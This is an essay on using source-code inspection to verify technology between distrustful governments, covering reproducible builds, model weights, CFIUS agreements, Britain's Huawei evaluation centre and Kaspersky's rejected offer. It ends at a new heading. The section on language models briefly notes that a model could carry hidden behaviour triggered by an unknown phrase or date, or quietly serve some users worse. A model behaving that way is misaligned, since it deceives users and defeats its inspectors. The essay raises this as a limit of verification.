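# Outside code inspection as a way to verify AI systems between governments that distrust each other

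## What an inspector can learn from source code, data and model weights

In outside code inspection, a technology company lets a body it does not control read the source code of its products, and sometimes watch the data that passes through them. Companies usually accept this because a foreign government distrusts the state they come from. Britain set up such an inspection for Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is based in China, offered the United States something similar for the algorithm that picks its videos. The idea is now also raised for artificial intelligence, where two governments that each expect the other to cheat might let inspectors examine their most capable systems. How much an inspector could establish depends a good deal on what the company hands over, because inspectors can learn different things from code,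 running programs, data and model weights, which are the numbers inside a trained model.

### Source code and the program that runs

Programmers write source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. A compiler translates it into an executable, or binary, the machine-readable file that the computer runs. Inspectors ask for the source code because executables are very hard for people to read. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), a study of a large open-source software collection, gives this difficulty as one reason why attacks on the building stage work so well.

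Reading source code teaches an inspector only about executables built from that code. Suppose a company shows an inspector a clean copy of its program, while its servers run an executable built from a second copy with ten extra lines that open a back door. The inspector would describe the clean copy accurately but miss the back door. This could happen without anyone at the company lying. An engineer may have patched the live version, or an intruder may have tampered with the machine that builds the executable.

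The remedy is binary equivalence: proof that the executable in use is the one that the inspected source code produces. In outline, the inspector

1. fixes the exact version of the source code under review;
2. builds it independently, with the same compiler, settings and supporting libraries that the company used;
3. takes a copy of the executable from the machine or product in service;
4. compares the two files, bit by bit.

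An inspector can link the source code they reviewed to the deployed program by building the code and checking that the result matches that program. The standard for the build comes from *Definitions*, published by Reproducible Builds, an open-source project that members of the Debian software community began in 2015. *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party, given the same source code, build environment and instructions, can recreate identical copies of the result.

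Ordinary software often fails this test for mundane reasons. *Lila* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring reproducibility, attributes the failures to various sources of non-determinism in the build process. For example, a compiler may stamp the date into the file or process its inputs in a different order on another machine. An inspector cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether a timestamp or a back door caused it, so somebody has to trace each difference to its origin. Huawei's equipment failed checks of this kind in Britain.

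*On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) describes a looser test, a tool called daleq that treats two executables as equivalent when their instructions differ only in patterns known to behave alike. It worked well at matching Java packages that developers had released to copies that Google and Oracle had built independently. An inspector who uses it must also trust its rules about which differences are harmless. That matters little between friendly companies, but I expect hostile governments would argue over every rule, so the strict bit-by-bit test is worth the trouble of making the build reproducible.

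Even an exact match does not rule out tampering, because the compiler is itself an executable, and a doctored compiler can insert instructions that appear in no source file. Two parties who both use it will get the same doctored result. Rebuilding everything from source code, including the compiler, would solve this, but *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) notes how hard it is to start a build from source code alone. Reproducibility also protects nobody until independent parties rebuild the software and compare results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) found very few such verifiers, even for open software that anyone may download. A company's secret code will typically have only one verifier, whom the company has admitted under contract.

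### Why a recommendation engine is more than its code

So far, the program's behaviour has followed from its instructions. That stops being true once a program contains learned parts. The simplest case is the recommendation engine, which picks, scores and ranks the items a user sees.

*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024), a federal appeals court ruling on the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, describes how TikTok's recommendation engine works. The engine first selects a pool of candidate videos for a user, using descriptions of the videos and the user's past behaviour. Machine-learning models then score each video by how appealing it is likely to be to that user. The engine ranks the videos by score, which helps determine what appears on the screen.

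The scoring step depends on weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Engineers write the form of the calculation, but a training program normally finds the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's predictions fit the record of what users watched.

A toy version shows what follows for an inspector. Let the engine judge each video on two signals between 0 and 1: how long the user will probably watch, and how well the topic matches the user's interests. The code contains one line of arithmetic:

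score = (a × predicted watch time) + (b × topic match)

The first video has signals of 0.8 and 0.1, and the second has 0.6 and 0.7. If training has produced the weights a = 1 and b = 0.1, the first video scores 0.81 and the second 0.67, so the user sees the first. If training has produced a = 1 and b = 0.5, the first scores 0.85 and the second 0.95, so the user sees the second. With a held at 1, the order flips when b passes one third. The code is identical in both cases, so an inspector who read all of it and proved binary equivalence still could not tell which video the user would see.

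Data matters in the same way. Suppose the code doesn't change and the weights stay at 1 and 0.1, but the user spends a week watching clips like the second video, which raises its predicted watch time from 0.6 to 0.8. The second video now scores 0.87 and beats the first video's 0.81.

An inspector who could also see the weights would do better here, but mostly because the toy has only two weights and both are labelled. Even then, the inspector couldn't tell from the number 0.5 how it was set. Training may have produced it because users like videos on their favourite topics, or an employee may have typed it in to promote a subject that the owner, or the owner's government, wanted promoted. A working engine can have millions of unlabelled weights, and retraining changes them continually.

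Some of what TikTok users see bypasses the ranking algorithm. The D.C. Circuit described how TikTok promotes specific videos ("heating") or limits them ("filtering") for commercial or other goals, and how both machines and people moderate content. To check these decisions, an inspector would need records of them and the rules behind them, as well as access to the recommendation engine.

### Language models

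The same imbalance is much greater in large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. A few thousand lines of code can be enough to run a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The code turns text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights in layer after layer, and turns the result back into text. An inspector can read all of it in days and learn the model's size and structure. But the weights and the operator's instructions almost entirely determine whether the model will refuse to help build a weapon, or will quietly write weaker software for one country's users than for another's. Replacing the weights with a different set changes the model's behaviour without any edit to the code.

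Model weights are easier to inspect than ordinary software in one respect. They need no compiling, so an inspector can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file under examination and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the operator's machines, provided the operator gives honest access to those machines. But weights have nothing like source code. The nearest equivalent is the training data together with the training program, and rebuilding a model from those would cost about as much as the original training and usually would not produce the same weights. An inspector can therefore have the complete, authentic model and still be unable to tell from the weights what it will do.

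### Four questions for an inspector

Public argument about inspection tends to run together four questions that need different evidence:

1. Is this the program that runs?
2. Does it contain flaws that an attacker could use?
3. Does it send data where it should not?
4. Will its owner use it, and will it behave, as promised?

A binary equivalence check shows whether the inspected source code matches the program in use, but only for one version at one time. Inspectors must repeat it after every update, and large online services update constantly. If the program runs on the company's own servers, the result also depends on who controls the servers and who picked the copy for comparison.

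Reading code is a reasonable way to look for flaws, but an inspector who finds none has not shown that the code is free of them. How strong the evidence is depends on the size of the code, the time available and the inspector's skill. Finding a flaw also doesn't reveal whether it was deliberate. A missing check on the length of a message looks the same whether an engineer forgot it or an intelligence service asked for it to be left out, so a government worried about sabotage may learn only that sabotage would be possible.

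Source code shows what data a program can send and to which addresses. To learn what it does send, someone has to monitor its traffic at a point where the inspector can read it unencrypted. Inspection is probably most useful for detecting forbidden transfers, because each one is a definite event that leaves traces. But an employee with legitimate access can copy records without using the inspected program, and the inspector can't see what a recipient does with data sent through a permitted channel.

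Governments care most about whether the owner will keep its promises, and code helps least with that question because the answer depends on future conduct, including choices the owner has not yet made. Testing helps more than reading the code, because an inspector can create dummy accounts or put thousands of questions to a model and record the results. But tests cover only the conditions the inspector thinks to try. A model may have hidden behaviour, which appears only under conditions the inspector does not know, such as a particular phrase or date. Even a perfect reading of the code was inadequate in the example with two videos and two weights, and a language model has far more possible inputs and weights.

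### CFIUS and mitigation agreements

An inspection also needs a legal basis that gives the inspector a right of entry and penalizes cheating. In the United States, this can come from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The CFIUS annual report for 2025 describes a review of up to 45 days, which an investigation can normally extend by another 45. If the committee finds a risk it cannot resolve, it can refer the deal to the President, who may block it or order a sale.

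Short of that, CFIUS can clear a deal under a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the company accepts controls and monitoring. The committee's own version is called a national security agreement. The law allows one only if CFIUS finds that other laws are inadequate to deal with the risk, that the measures will resolve it, and that they are reasonably calculated to be effective, verifiable and open to monitoring. The four questions bear on whether the measures are verifiable. A promise to keep data on American servers is far easier to verify than a promise that a ranking model will treat all political views alike.

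Companies sign CFIUS agreements with federal agencies. Seven agencies signed for the government in the 15 cases that CFIUS cleared with agreements in 2025. Treasury and at least one other agency then monitor each agreement. People inside the company, such as a security officer, do much of the daily work. CFIUS expects them to act in the national security interest of the United States and to meet the agencies without other company representatives present. CFIUS can also bring in outside monitors and auditors with technical expertise. Under TikTok's proposed agreement of 2022, which the government rejected, the American software company Oracle would have inspected the source code.

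Code inspection is an accepted tool in this system, though apparently not a central one. CFIUS includes "periodic source code reviews and testing" among the sample measures in its published guide to risks. The examples in its annual report for 2025 mostly concern people, places and access, such as separate computer networks, limits on who may enter a facility, approved security officers, and notice before data moves.

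A rule in the Federal Register (2024) sets the maximum penalty for each violation of an agreement made since 26 December 2024 at the greatest of $5 million, the value of the violator's interest in the American business, and the value of the deal. The largest penalty CFIUS has published is $60 million, against the telephone company T-Mobile in 2024. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and to report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS has imposed other penalties for missed deadlines for selling a business, the removal of a company's independent directors, and forged documents. None of the published descriptions of these penalties mentions a discovery in source code. CFIUS can also reopen its review of a deal, agree a plan to fix the problem, or ask a court for an order.

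At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its agencies made 40 site visits that year, roughly one for every six. They had made 79 in 2024. The law firm Covington, in *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026), attributes the fall mainly to staff losses, competing duties and pauses on spending and travel. Officials had already told the GAO, the audit office of Congress, in 2024 that staffing affected their monitoring. The system therefore relies on companies to be candid. Most violations come to light because companies report themselves, according to remarks published by the regulatory news service MLex (2026).

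American policy has turned against long-running agreements. The presidential memorandum *America First Investment Policy* (February 2025) said the government would stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, a group that includes China and Russia. It said agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time. Covington's *Efficiencies and Enforcement Trends in CFIUS and Related Regulations* (2026) reported that CFIUS seemed willing to end agreements whose original purpose no longer applied, and to trim others.

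The effect of the memorandum itself is harder to judge. CFIUS ended 23 agreements and conditions in 2025, more than it added, but Covington notes that it also ended more than it added in 2024. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the share of full filings that CFIUS cleared with mitigation at about 15% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. The share was about 7% in 2025, so most of the decline came before the policy. CFIUS also applied mitigation measures of some kind to 25 filings in 2025, as many as in 2024.

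Still, the preference for actions with an end date matters for code inspection. A company can finish selling a subsidiary or moving its data to American servers, but an inspector who has to vouch for a program that changes every week must keep inspecting it. For a company from an adversary country, that is close to the kind of open-ended obligation the memorandum set out to stop.

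## Britain's inspection centre for Huawei equipment

Britain began an open-ended inspection of this kind in 2010. BT, the country's largest telephone company, had signed a major contract for Huawei equipment in 2005, and the government wanted a way to manage the risk of depending on it. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Silicon UK reported an opening ceremony on 24 November 2010. Engineers at the centre looked for weaknesses in the hardware and source code of Huawei products that British operators used or planned to use.

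### An inspector that Huawei owned

Huawei owned the centre, funded it and employed its staff. According to Verdict, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms in 2020, said this arrangement was meant to protect the company's intellectual property. Huawei was presumably more willing to send its code to its own subsidiary than to a foreign intelligence agency.

In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei employees were policing themselves and said that only staff of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, should test the equipment, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Security Adviser To Review Huawei Cell*. The Prime Minister's National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre. The government let Huawei keep running it but set up an Oversight Board in early 2014 to supervise it. Most of what the public knows about the centre comes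 from the Board's annual reports.

GCHQ controlled who worked at the centre. Every employee needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it. The centre removed three recruits who failed vetting in 2017 and another in 2018. GCHQ also led the search for a new head of the centre (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2016). Huawei drafted the job description and GCHQ agreed to it. Ciaran Martin, then GCHQ's director general for cyber security, chaired the interview panel, which included Huawei's global security officer. The panel chose David Pollington of Microsoft, who flew to Shenzhen so that Huawei could ratify the appointment.

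The centre agreed its inspection priorities with network operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that took over this work in 2016. An NCSC technical director signed off each year's programme. In principle the NCSC had sole discretion over which products mattered, but the HCSEC Oversight Board complained in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice during the previous year.

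The chief executive of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board. The deputy chair was Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei, and two managers of Huawei's British business sat on it too. The other members were the head of the centre, officials from several ministries, and security chiefs from BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the right to decide if members disagreed. Every report from 2016 to 2021 with a recorded vote was unanimous, so Huawei's executives agreed to some severe criticism of their company.

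The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year. The auditors, who held the same clearance as the inspectors, checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring, purchasing, work plan or reports. They did not judge the quality of the technical work, the security of the building and its computers, or whether it was sensible for Huawei to own the centre.

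The auditors found no major problem in any year on record. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) listed some small ones. Huawei had delivered eight of 57 requested hardware and software items late, and it had received three reports on minor flaws before the NCSC or the operators formally received them. The following year, six of nine hardware deliveries were late. The letter giving the centre's head authority over money and staff also expired in December 2020 before Huawei issued a new one. The Board was satisfied that none of this had affected the inspectors' work, but their independence depended partly on a document that Huawei had to renew.

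### What the inspectors found

The team was small for the job, with 30 people in early 2016, 38 at the end of 2018, and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. It did two main kinds of work. In a product evaluation, the team tested one piece of equipment by itself. In a solution evaluation, it recreated part of an operator's network in the laboratory, with the operator's real settings where possible, and attacked it as an adversary might.

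| Year of work | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in quality |

The figures for 2020 add up to 30 reports, plus a study of software quality. The pandemic kept staff out of the secure building for part of that year. Before then, the centre was broadly meeting the NCSC's target of evaluating every relevant product at least once every two years.

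From 2012 the inspectors sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. They could make an exception for a flaw of national importance, and in 2019 they withheld the full details of one from Huawei while Britain worked out how to protect its networks. This is decent evidence that the inspectors were independent of Huawei, and perhaps better evidence than the audits, because a company is unlikely to want others to learn about a serious flaw in its product before it does.

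The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were elementary, such as default passwords, weak cryptography, and programs that an outsider could crash with a malformed message. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and a few badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse.

In the most detailed public example, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) published a comparison of two successive versions of the software for a 4G base station. Huawei had meant the later version to include all its recent improvements. The earlier one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases. With so many copies, an engineer who fixes a flaw in one can easily leave it in the others. Huawei had cut the number to six in the later version, but the software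 still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The inspectors also checked how the software copied data in memory. Some standard copying functions never check whether the data will fit, so an attacker who sends too much can overwrite other parts of the program. Huawei's own rules required its programmers to use safer functions, which take the size of the destination as an extra input and do not write past its end. On one circuit board that handled messages from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions still used unsafe versions, as did 22% of those to another family.

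Worse, some functions with safe names accepted the size limit, discarded it and called the unsafe function. A reviewer who skimmed the source code would have seen the approved name and passed it. The inspectors had also counted calls in the executable, where the names couldn't hide the unsafe ones. The Board thought that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice", though as much to evade their own company's rules as to deceive the British.

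### Trying to rebuild Huawei's software

These findings applied to British networks only if the equipment there ran the code that the inspectors had read. The plan had always included proving this match, known as binary equivalence, but the centre took most of a decade to obtain any proof.

The inspectors first tried in 2011 but failed because they had only part of the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting the source code for the features that British operators had bought and sending only that to Banbury. The Board was still hopeful in 2016, when it wrote that the centre's initial work on the problem "shows promise". In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply the full code and the environments in which it built its products. It redelivered the code for every product over the following year, and the inspectors found that every new package contained more code than the old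 one.

The NCSC and the centre asked Huawei to analyse four products from different parts of its range, and Huawei's engineers could not reliably reproduce their own builds of any of them. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) recorded that, after much joint work, they managed it for one product, a piece of broadband equipment. However, no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. Huawei delivered new builds of the remaining three products during 2018, but the centre had not finished checking them by the end of the year.

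The test was already looser than a bit-by-bit match. The centre wanted an executable equivalent to Huawei's release, though not necessarily identical, with any differences easy to explain.

The inspectors traced the trouble to the way Huawei assembled its software:

- Huawei compiled its code on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that ought to start each build empty. Many of them still held source code and other debris from earlier builds.
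- Some compilers were long out of support and did not always produce the same output from the same input. Others optimised the program differently depending on settings in the machine.
- Components with the same version number sometimes had significantly different contents, and some went back to an older version when the overall product moved to a newer one.

Someone repeating the official steps could therefore get a different program, even inside Huawei. The NCSC's predecessor had first demanded proper control over these things in 2010. The centre reported many of the same faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings. By early 2019 the Board doubted that it was worth continuing to match builds one at a time, and the centre and the NCSC thought the effort would be better spent redesigning the build process from scratch.

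None of this shows that Huawei was substituting code, since an honest company with such untidy build machines would also fail the test. Britain could in theory have built the software itself, but it would have had to use the same machines and compilers.

The situation had improved by the end of 2019. The centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds, and the Board accepted that the inspectors had examined the software those products were really running. Huawei had simplified its build process for some products, and it promised equivalence for every official release of the network equipment it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because each match was still a special project for the British rather than a normal result of how Huawei made software. The 2021 report again gives a figure of eight builds but does not state whether they were new.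 It covers only the period up to December 2020, so it cannot show whether Huawei kept the promise.

Eight builds is also a small number, given that the centre carried out 42 product evaluations in 2019 alone and Huawei kept changing its products for different customers. That year the four British operators had five versions of its 5G base station between them, and the inspectors had to analyse each separately. Huawei said all five belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so it could not rely on testing done by others abroad.

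### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board told the National Security Adviser that the centre had provided assurance that any risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated", although the Board already knew that Huawei's code fell short of good industry practice. The Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached the same conclusion about the risks.

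The Board became more critical in July 2018, when it said it could provide only "limited assurance". It could not trace the executables in British networks back to the source code that the inspectors had read. It had also learned that many products ran on another supplier's old operating system. Standard support for that system would end in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep the products going for longer. All programs on the system shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could expose the rest.

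The Board asked Huawei for a credible plan to repair one product, the 4G base station. The document Huawei delivered in October 2018 mostly described how its processes were supposed to work. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The NCSC regarded this as an initial budget for activities not yet specified, and a year later it still saw no sign of a genuine transformation. The Board noted that Huawei had been making similar strongly worded commitments since 2012 without discernible results.

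Huawei did better at repairing individual flaws. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the Board called extraordinary action. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but it also added a command that switched off the product's backup defences. By the end of 2020 it had rewritten some of the code, and the Board considered these flaws fixed, along with every other vulnerability that the centre reported that year. Huawei and the operators had also updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards that ran the old operating system. Nearly a quarter more had reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to deal with.

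Yet the Board concluded that there had been "no overall improvement" in 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected. Huawei repaired the flaws that inspectors identified but did not change the habits that produced them, so the next evaluation found more.

The verdicts worsened mainly because the inspectors learned how much they didn't know, not because the equipment got worse. The Board said explicitly that limited assurance did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than before. Even that limited assurance depended on the inspectors' work, because they understood the existing defects well enough that the NCSC could, if necessary, tell Huawei how to repair them. They had no such knowledge of products new to Britain.

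### The question of Chinese interference

In 2019 and 2020 the Board reported that the NCSC did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". It attributed them to poor engineering. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted the Board's sentence about state interference.

This judgement deserves some weight because it came from an intelligence agency with strong reason to look for sabotage, and because the number of careless mistakes makes carelessness a good explanation. But it covers only the defects the inspectors found, not code they had not examined or could not match to a running product. They also could not easily have picked out one deliberate flaw among several hundred accidental ones. The accidental flaws were themselves dangerous, because any capable attacker, including a Chinese one, could exploit them.

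The finding also did little to change how the government treated Huawei, since some of the government's concerns did not depend on the quality of the code. Ministers classed the company as a high-risk vendor partly because of possible links between Chinese companies and the Chinese state, according to an answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*.

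### American sanctions and the removal order

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, and later added Huawei's British business. Because the centre was legally part of that business, the sanctions also applied to the inspectors and delayed some of their testing tools. Meanwhile, Huawei started replacing American components with parts from elsewhere. The centre's first look at the modified products suggested that it would need to put much more effort into examining hardware, and might have to evaluate fewer products as a result.

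Britain still chose inspection at first. On 28 January 2020 the government decided that Huawei could stay in the networks under restrictions, with the centre's continued work as one of the conditions. In May the United States tightened its rules to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs without a licence. The NCSC analysed the effect on Huawei's supply chain and, according to the Board's later summary, was concerned that for some products neither it nor the centre would still be able to provide sufficient assurance.

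On 14 July 2020 the government reversed its decision. Operators would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The Board had no part in this, and no discovery in the source code prompted it. The technical argument was that a decade of experience with Huawei's products was worth much less once Huawei had to redesign them around unfamiliar chips. That argument was reasonable, but it may not have been the only one that counted, because the United States had been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei.

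The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the power to enforce it. In October 2022 they used the Act to make the 2027 deadline binding, and gave operators until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei from the core of their networks, the central systems that route traffic and handle customers' data.

The centre stayed open after the reversal. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved it into a new subsidiary, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List. The Board called this the only way to keep the centre running, but expected operators to submit far fewer new products. The Board also stopped publishing its annual report. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries had decided to shelve it while she was culture secretary. The centre was still operating in Banbury at that point.

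The government has since closed the Oversight Board. The science ministry, which now handles telecoms, said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The closure leaves the laboratory's status unclear. As of December 2026, operators have about a year left before the 2027 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks.

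British policy now relies on operators' duties and on bans. In April 2026 a minister answered a question about components from risky countries by citing the 2021 Act, which makes operators responsible for the risks in their supply chains (Parallel Parliament, *Telecommunications*, 2026). In August the government proposed extending the powers it had used against Huawei to cover suppliers in energy, water, transport, health and other sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that ministers could use the new powers without publicly naming the supplier or sending it a copy of the order.

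### Did inspection work?

The NCSC told the Board in 2019 and again in 2020 that the discovery of so many problems showed the model "working properly". There are good reasons for this view. Operators learned about serious flaws in their networks and could act on them, and as of the 2020 report the NCSC knew of no case in which anyone had exploited them in Britain. The public also learned a surprising amount, with Huawei's consent. Ministers were still proud of this openness in December 2020, when the UK Government's *Government Response to the Committee's Second Report of Session 2019–21* said Britain had published more of its security assessments of 5G and telecoms networks than any other country.

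Ten years of inspection do not seem to have made Huawei write secure software, which is the case against the centre. But the inspectors had few means of forcing Huawei to improve. They could describe bad practice, and the NCSC could insist on particular repairs. The Board had no power over what operators bought, so Huawei could receive a damning report and go on selling. An inspection regime that made purchases depend on inspection results might have done better.

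Inspection did not settle whether Britain could trust Huawei either. This is less clearly a failure, because the government never asked the centre to settle it. The centre existed because Britain did not trust Huawei, and its job was to find out whether the risks of using Huawei's equipment could be managed anyway. For equipment already in the networks, the answer was a qualified yes. For future equipment, the Board was doubtful even before the American rules changed, and afterwards the NCSC would no longer vouch for some of it.

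The early years are harder to defend, because the Board gave its two most reassuring verdicts, in 2016 and 2017, before Huawei had finished handing over the full source code. Britain got that code six years after the first attempt to rebuild a product, even though it had advantages few inspectors will have: a permanent laboratory, staff with intelligence clearances, and a supplier that badly wanted to keep its British customers. A government that buys nothing from the company it wants to inspect would have much less to bargain with.

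## Kaspersky's offer to the United States, and Western code shown to Russia and China

Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow, was keen to keep its American customers, like Huawei in Britain. It eventually offered American officials a reviewer who could stop its code from reaching customers, but the Commerce Department still banned its products. Britain never had a reviewer with that power over Huawei's code.

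### What Kaspersky showed its visitors

In mid-2017 senior American intelligence officials advised Congress to avoid Kaspersky's products. According to Lin's *On the Inspection of Anti-Virus Source Code* (2017), the founder, Eugene Kaspersky, responded by offering the source code for inspection. Meyer's *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again* (2017) reported that by October the Department of Homeland Security had banned federal agencies from using the products, and the company had announced what it called a comprehensive transparency initiative. The company opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in November 2018.

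Visitors to a centre can read the source code, the records of how Kaspersky tests it, and every version of the company's software and threat-database updates. They can also rebuild the programs from the source code to check that they match the ones Kaspersky distributes. At first Kaspersky opened only its main products to review. In July 2023 it added all its other products that run on customers' own machines, according to Kaspersky's *Five years of Transparency* (2023).

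Kaspersky gives visitors read-only access under the guidance of its experts, and it can refuse a request on security grounds. It also says it will never admit an intelligence or law enforcement agency that has "a mandate and/or capability for cyber-offensive operations" (Kaspersky). This precaution is sensible, but it shuts out many of the people best able to find a well-hidden flaw. It would presumably exclude GCHQ, which vetted the inspectors of Huawei's code and also takes part in offensive operations.

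Few visitors seem to have used the centres to review source code, their main purpose. Kaspersky (2022) counted just over 25 visits in the first four years and said that source code reviews "happen only occasionally". Most visitors wanted to know how the company handled data. Kaspersky gave the plausible explanation that many organisations lack the skills to review code, and it began offering training. As of 2026 Kaspersky lists 13 centres, but those in Rome and Utrecht opened offering only a general overview, and the American one has closed.

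Kaspersky also pays an accounting firm to audit how it produces its threat databases. The auditors found that strong controls protect the databases from unauthorised changes. This is useful evidence that a hacker or rogue employee would struggle to alter them, but it gives little assurance about the case that worried Washington, in which the Russian government orders a change and the company's managers authorise it.

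### The offer to the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, under a power separate from that of CFIUS. It took up Kaspersky's case after a referral from the Justice Department in August 2021 and proposed a ban in October 2023. Kaspersky answered in January 2024 with a set of mitigation measures. The company described them publicly a month after the final decision, in Kaspersky's *A shield of trust*:

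- Kaspersky would store and process local users' data in their own country or a close ally, and restrict access for its staff elsewhere. Local teams would analyse malware and write the means of detecting it.
- An outside reviewer would periodically check the data that the products sent back to the company.
- An independent body reporting to a local regulator would review new code and threat-database updates. Under the strictest option, nothing would reach customers until the reviewer had approved and signed it.

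The reviewer would also get the complete history of the source code and a copy of the system Kaspersky uses to build its programs, so it could compile the programs itself and compare the results.

This was a serious offer to guard against code that Kaspersky might plant in its products, because the reviewer could have blocked such code, whereas Huawei's inspectors could only report what they found. However, antivirus companies constantly send out updates to counter new malware, and delaying them for review leaves customers exposed. Kaspersky also offered a version in which updates went out without waiting for approval, but the reviewer might then discover a malicious one only after customers had installed it.

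### Why the department refused

The US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) rejected Kaspersky's proposed measures, individually and in combination. It banned new sales from 20 July 2024 and updates for existing American customers from 29 September. Kaspersky may still sell training, consulting and threat reports.

The department started from Russian law, which requires companies to help the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Kaspersky did not dispute this. The department thought that changing the company's American staff and operations would do little while these remained tied to the business in Russia. Kaspersky's leaders could also rewrite its internal data rules at any time.

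On source code, the department said the proposals "did not adequately address the technical risks associated with source code vulnerabilities", because engineers largely design the software outside the United States. It thought those engineers could deliberately build in weaknesses. The public text does not cover whether an outside reviewer would catch them, and any such analysis is in a confidential appendix. A reviewer would probably have struggled, as Huawei's inspectors did, to tell deliberate flaws from accidental ones. The department also said that none of Kaspersky's measures was "completely effective in mitigating the identified risks", and no code review could meet that standard.

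The argument about updates is stronger. The department feared that Kaspersky could "strategically delay or prevent malware signature updates from reaching certain customers". A signature is a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware, and the antivirus program blocks incoming files that match a signature in its database. Kaspersky could therefore deny a customer this protection against a Russian spying tool by withholding the tool's signature, without adding any malicious code.

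Lin had explained in 2017 that inspecting Kaspersky's database would show what malware the program can catch, but not why a signature is missing. Every company's database is incomplete, so a gap may be an ordinary oversight or the result of a request from Russian intelligence. Even if several competitors had the signature, an inspector could conclude only that Kaspersky had either left it out on purpose or done worse work. The same problem applies to the more general rules that antivirus programs use to spot unfamiliar malware.

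The proposed reviewer would not have helped much here, because the power to block updates does not help when Kaspersky withholds them. Kaspersky's local teams might have helped, because they could have written signatures for malware they found themselves. But they would still have worked for Kaspersky, and the department concluded that the measures did not address "intentional withholding of new threat signatures".

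Finally, the department objected that "Kaspersky does not have to affirmatively inject malware through its own code", because the company could tell Russian hackers what it knew. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, and by scanning computers worldwide, Kaspersky finds new flaws in other companies' programs and learns which devices run them. An employee could pass on a list of these flaws and devices without leaving any trace in the source code.

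Kaspersky says the department "simply ignored" its proposal. The determination does address the measures in general terms, but outsiders cannot judge how carefully officials considered them, because the details are confidential. Kaspersky's complaint about a lack of evidence is stronger, since the public text describes no case in which the company misused its software for the Russian state. In its immediate reply, Kaspersky (2024) blamed the decision on "the present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns".

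The concerns were theoretical because they were about what Russia could make the company do in future, so a clean record would not have answered them. That makes the refusal defensible, but it also means Kaspersky probably could not have changed the outcome by opening more of its code.

### Western code in Russian and Chinese hands

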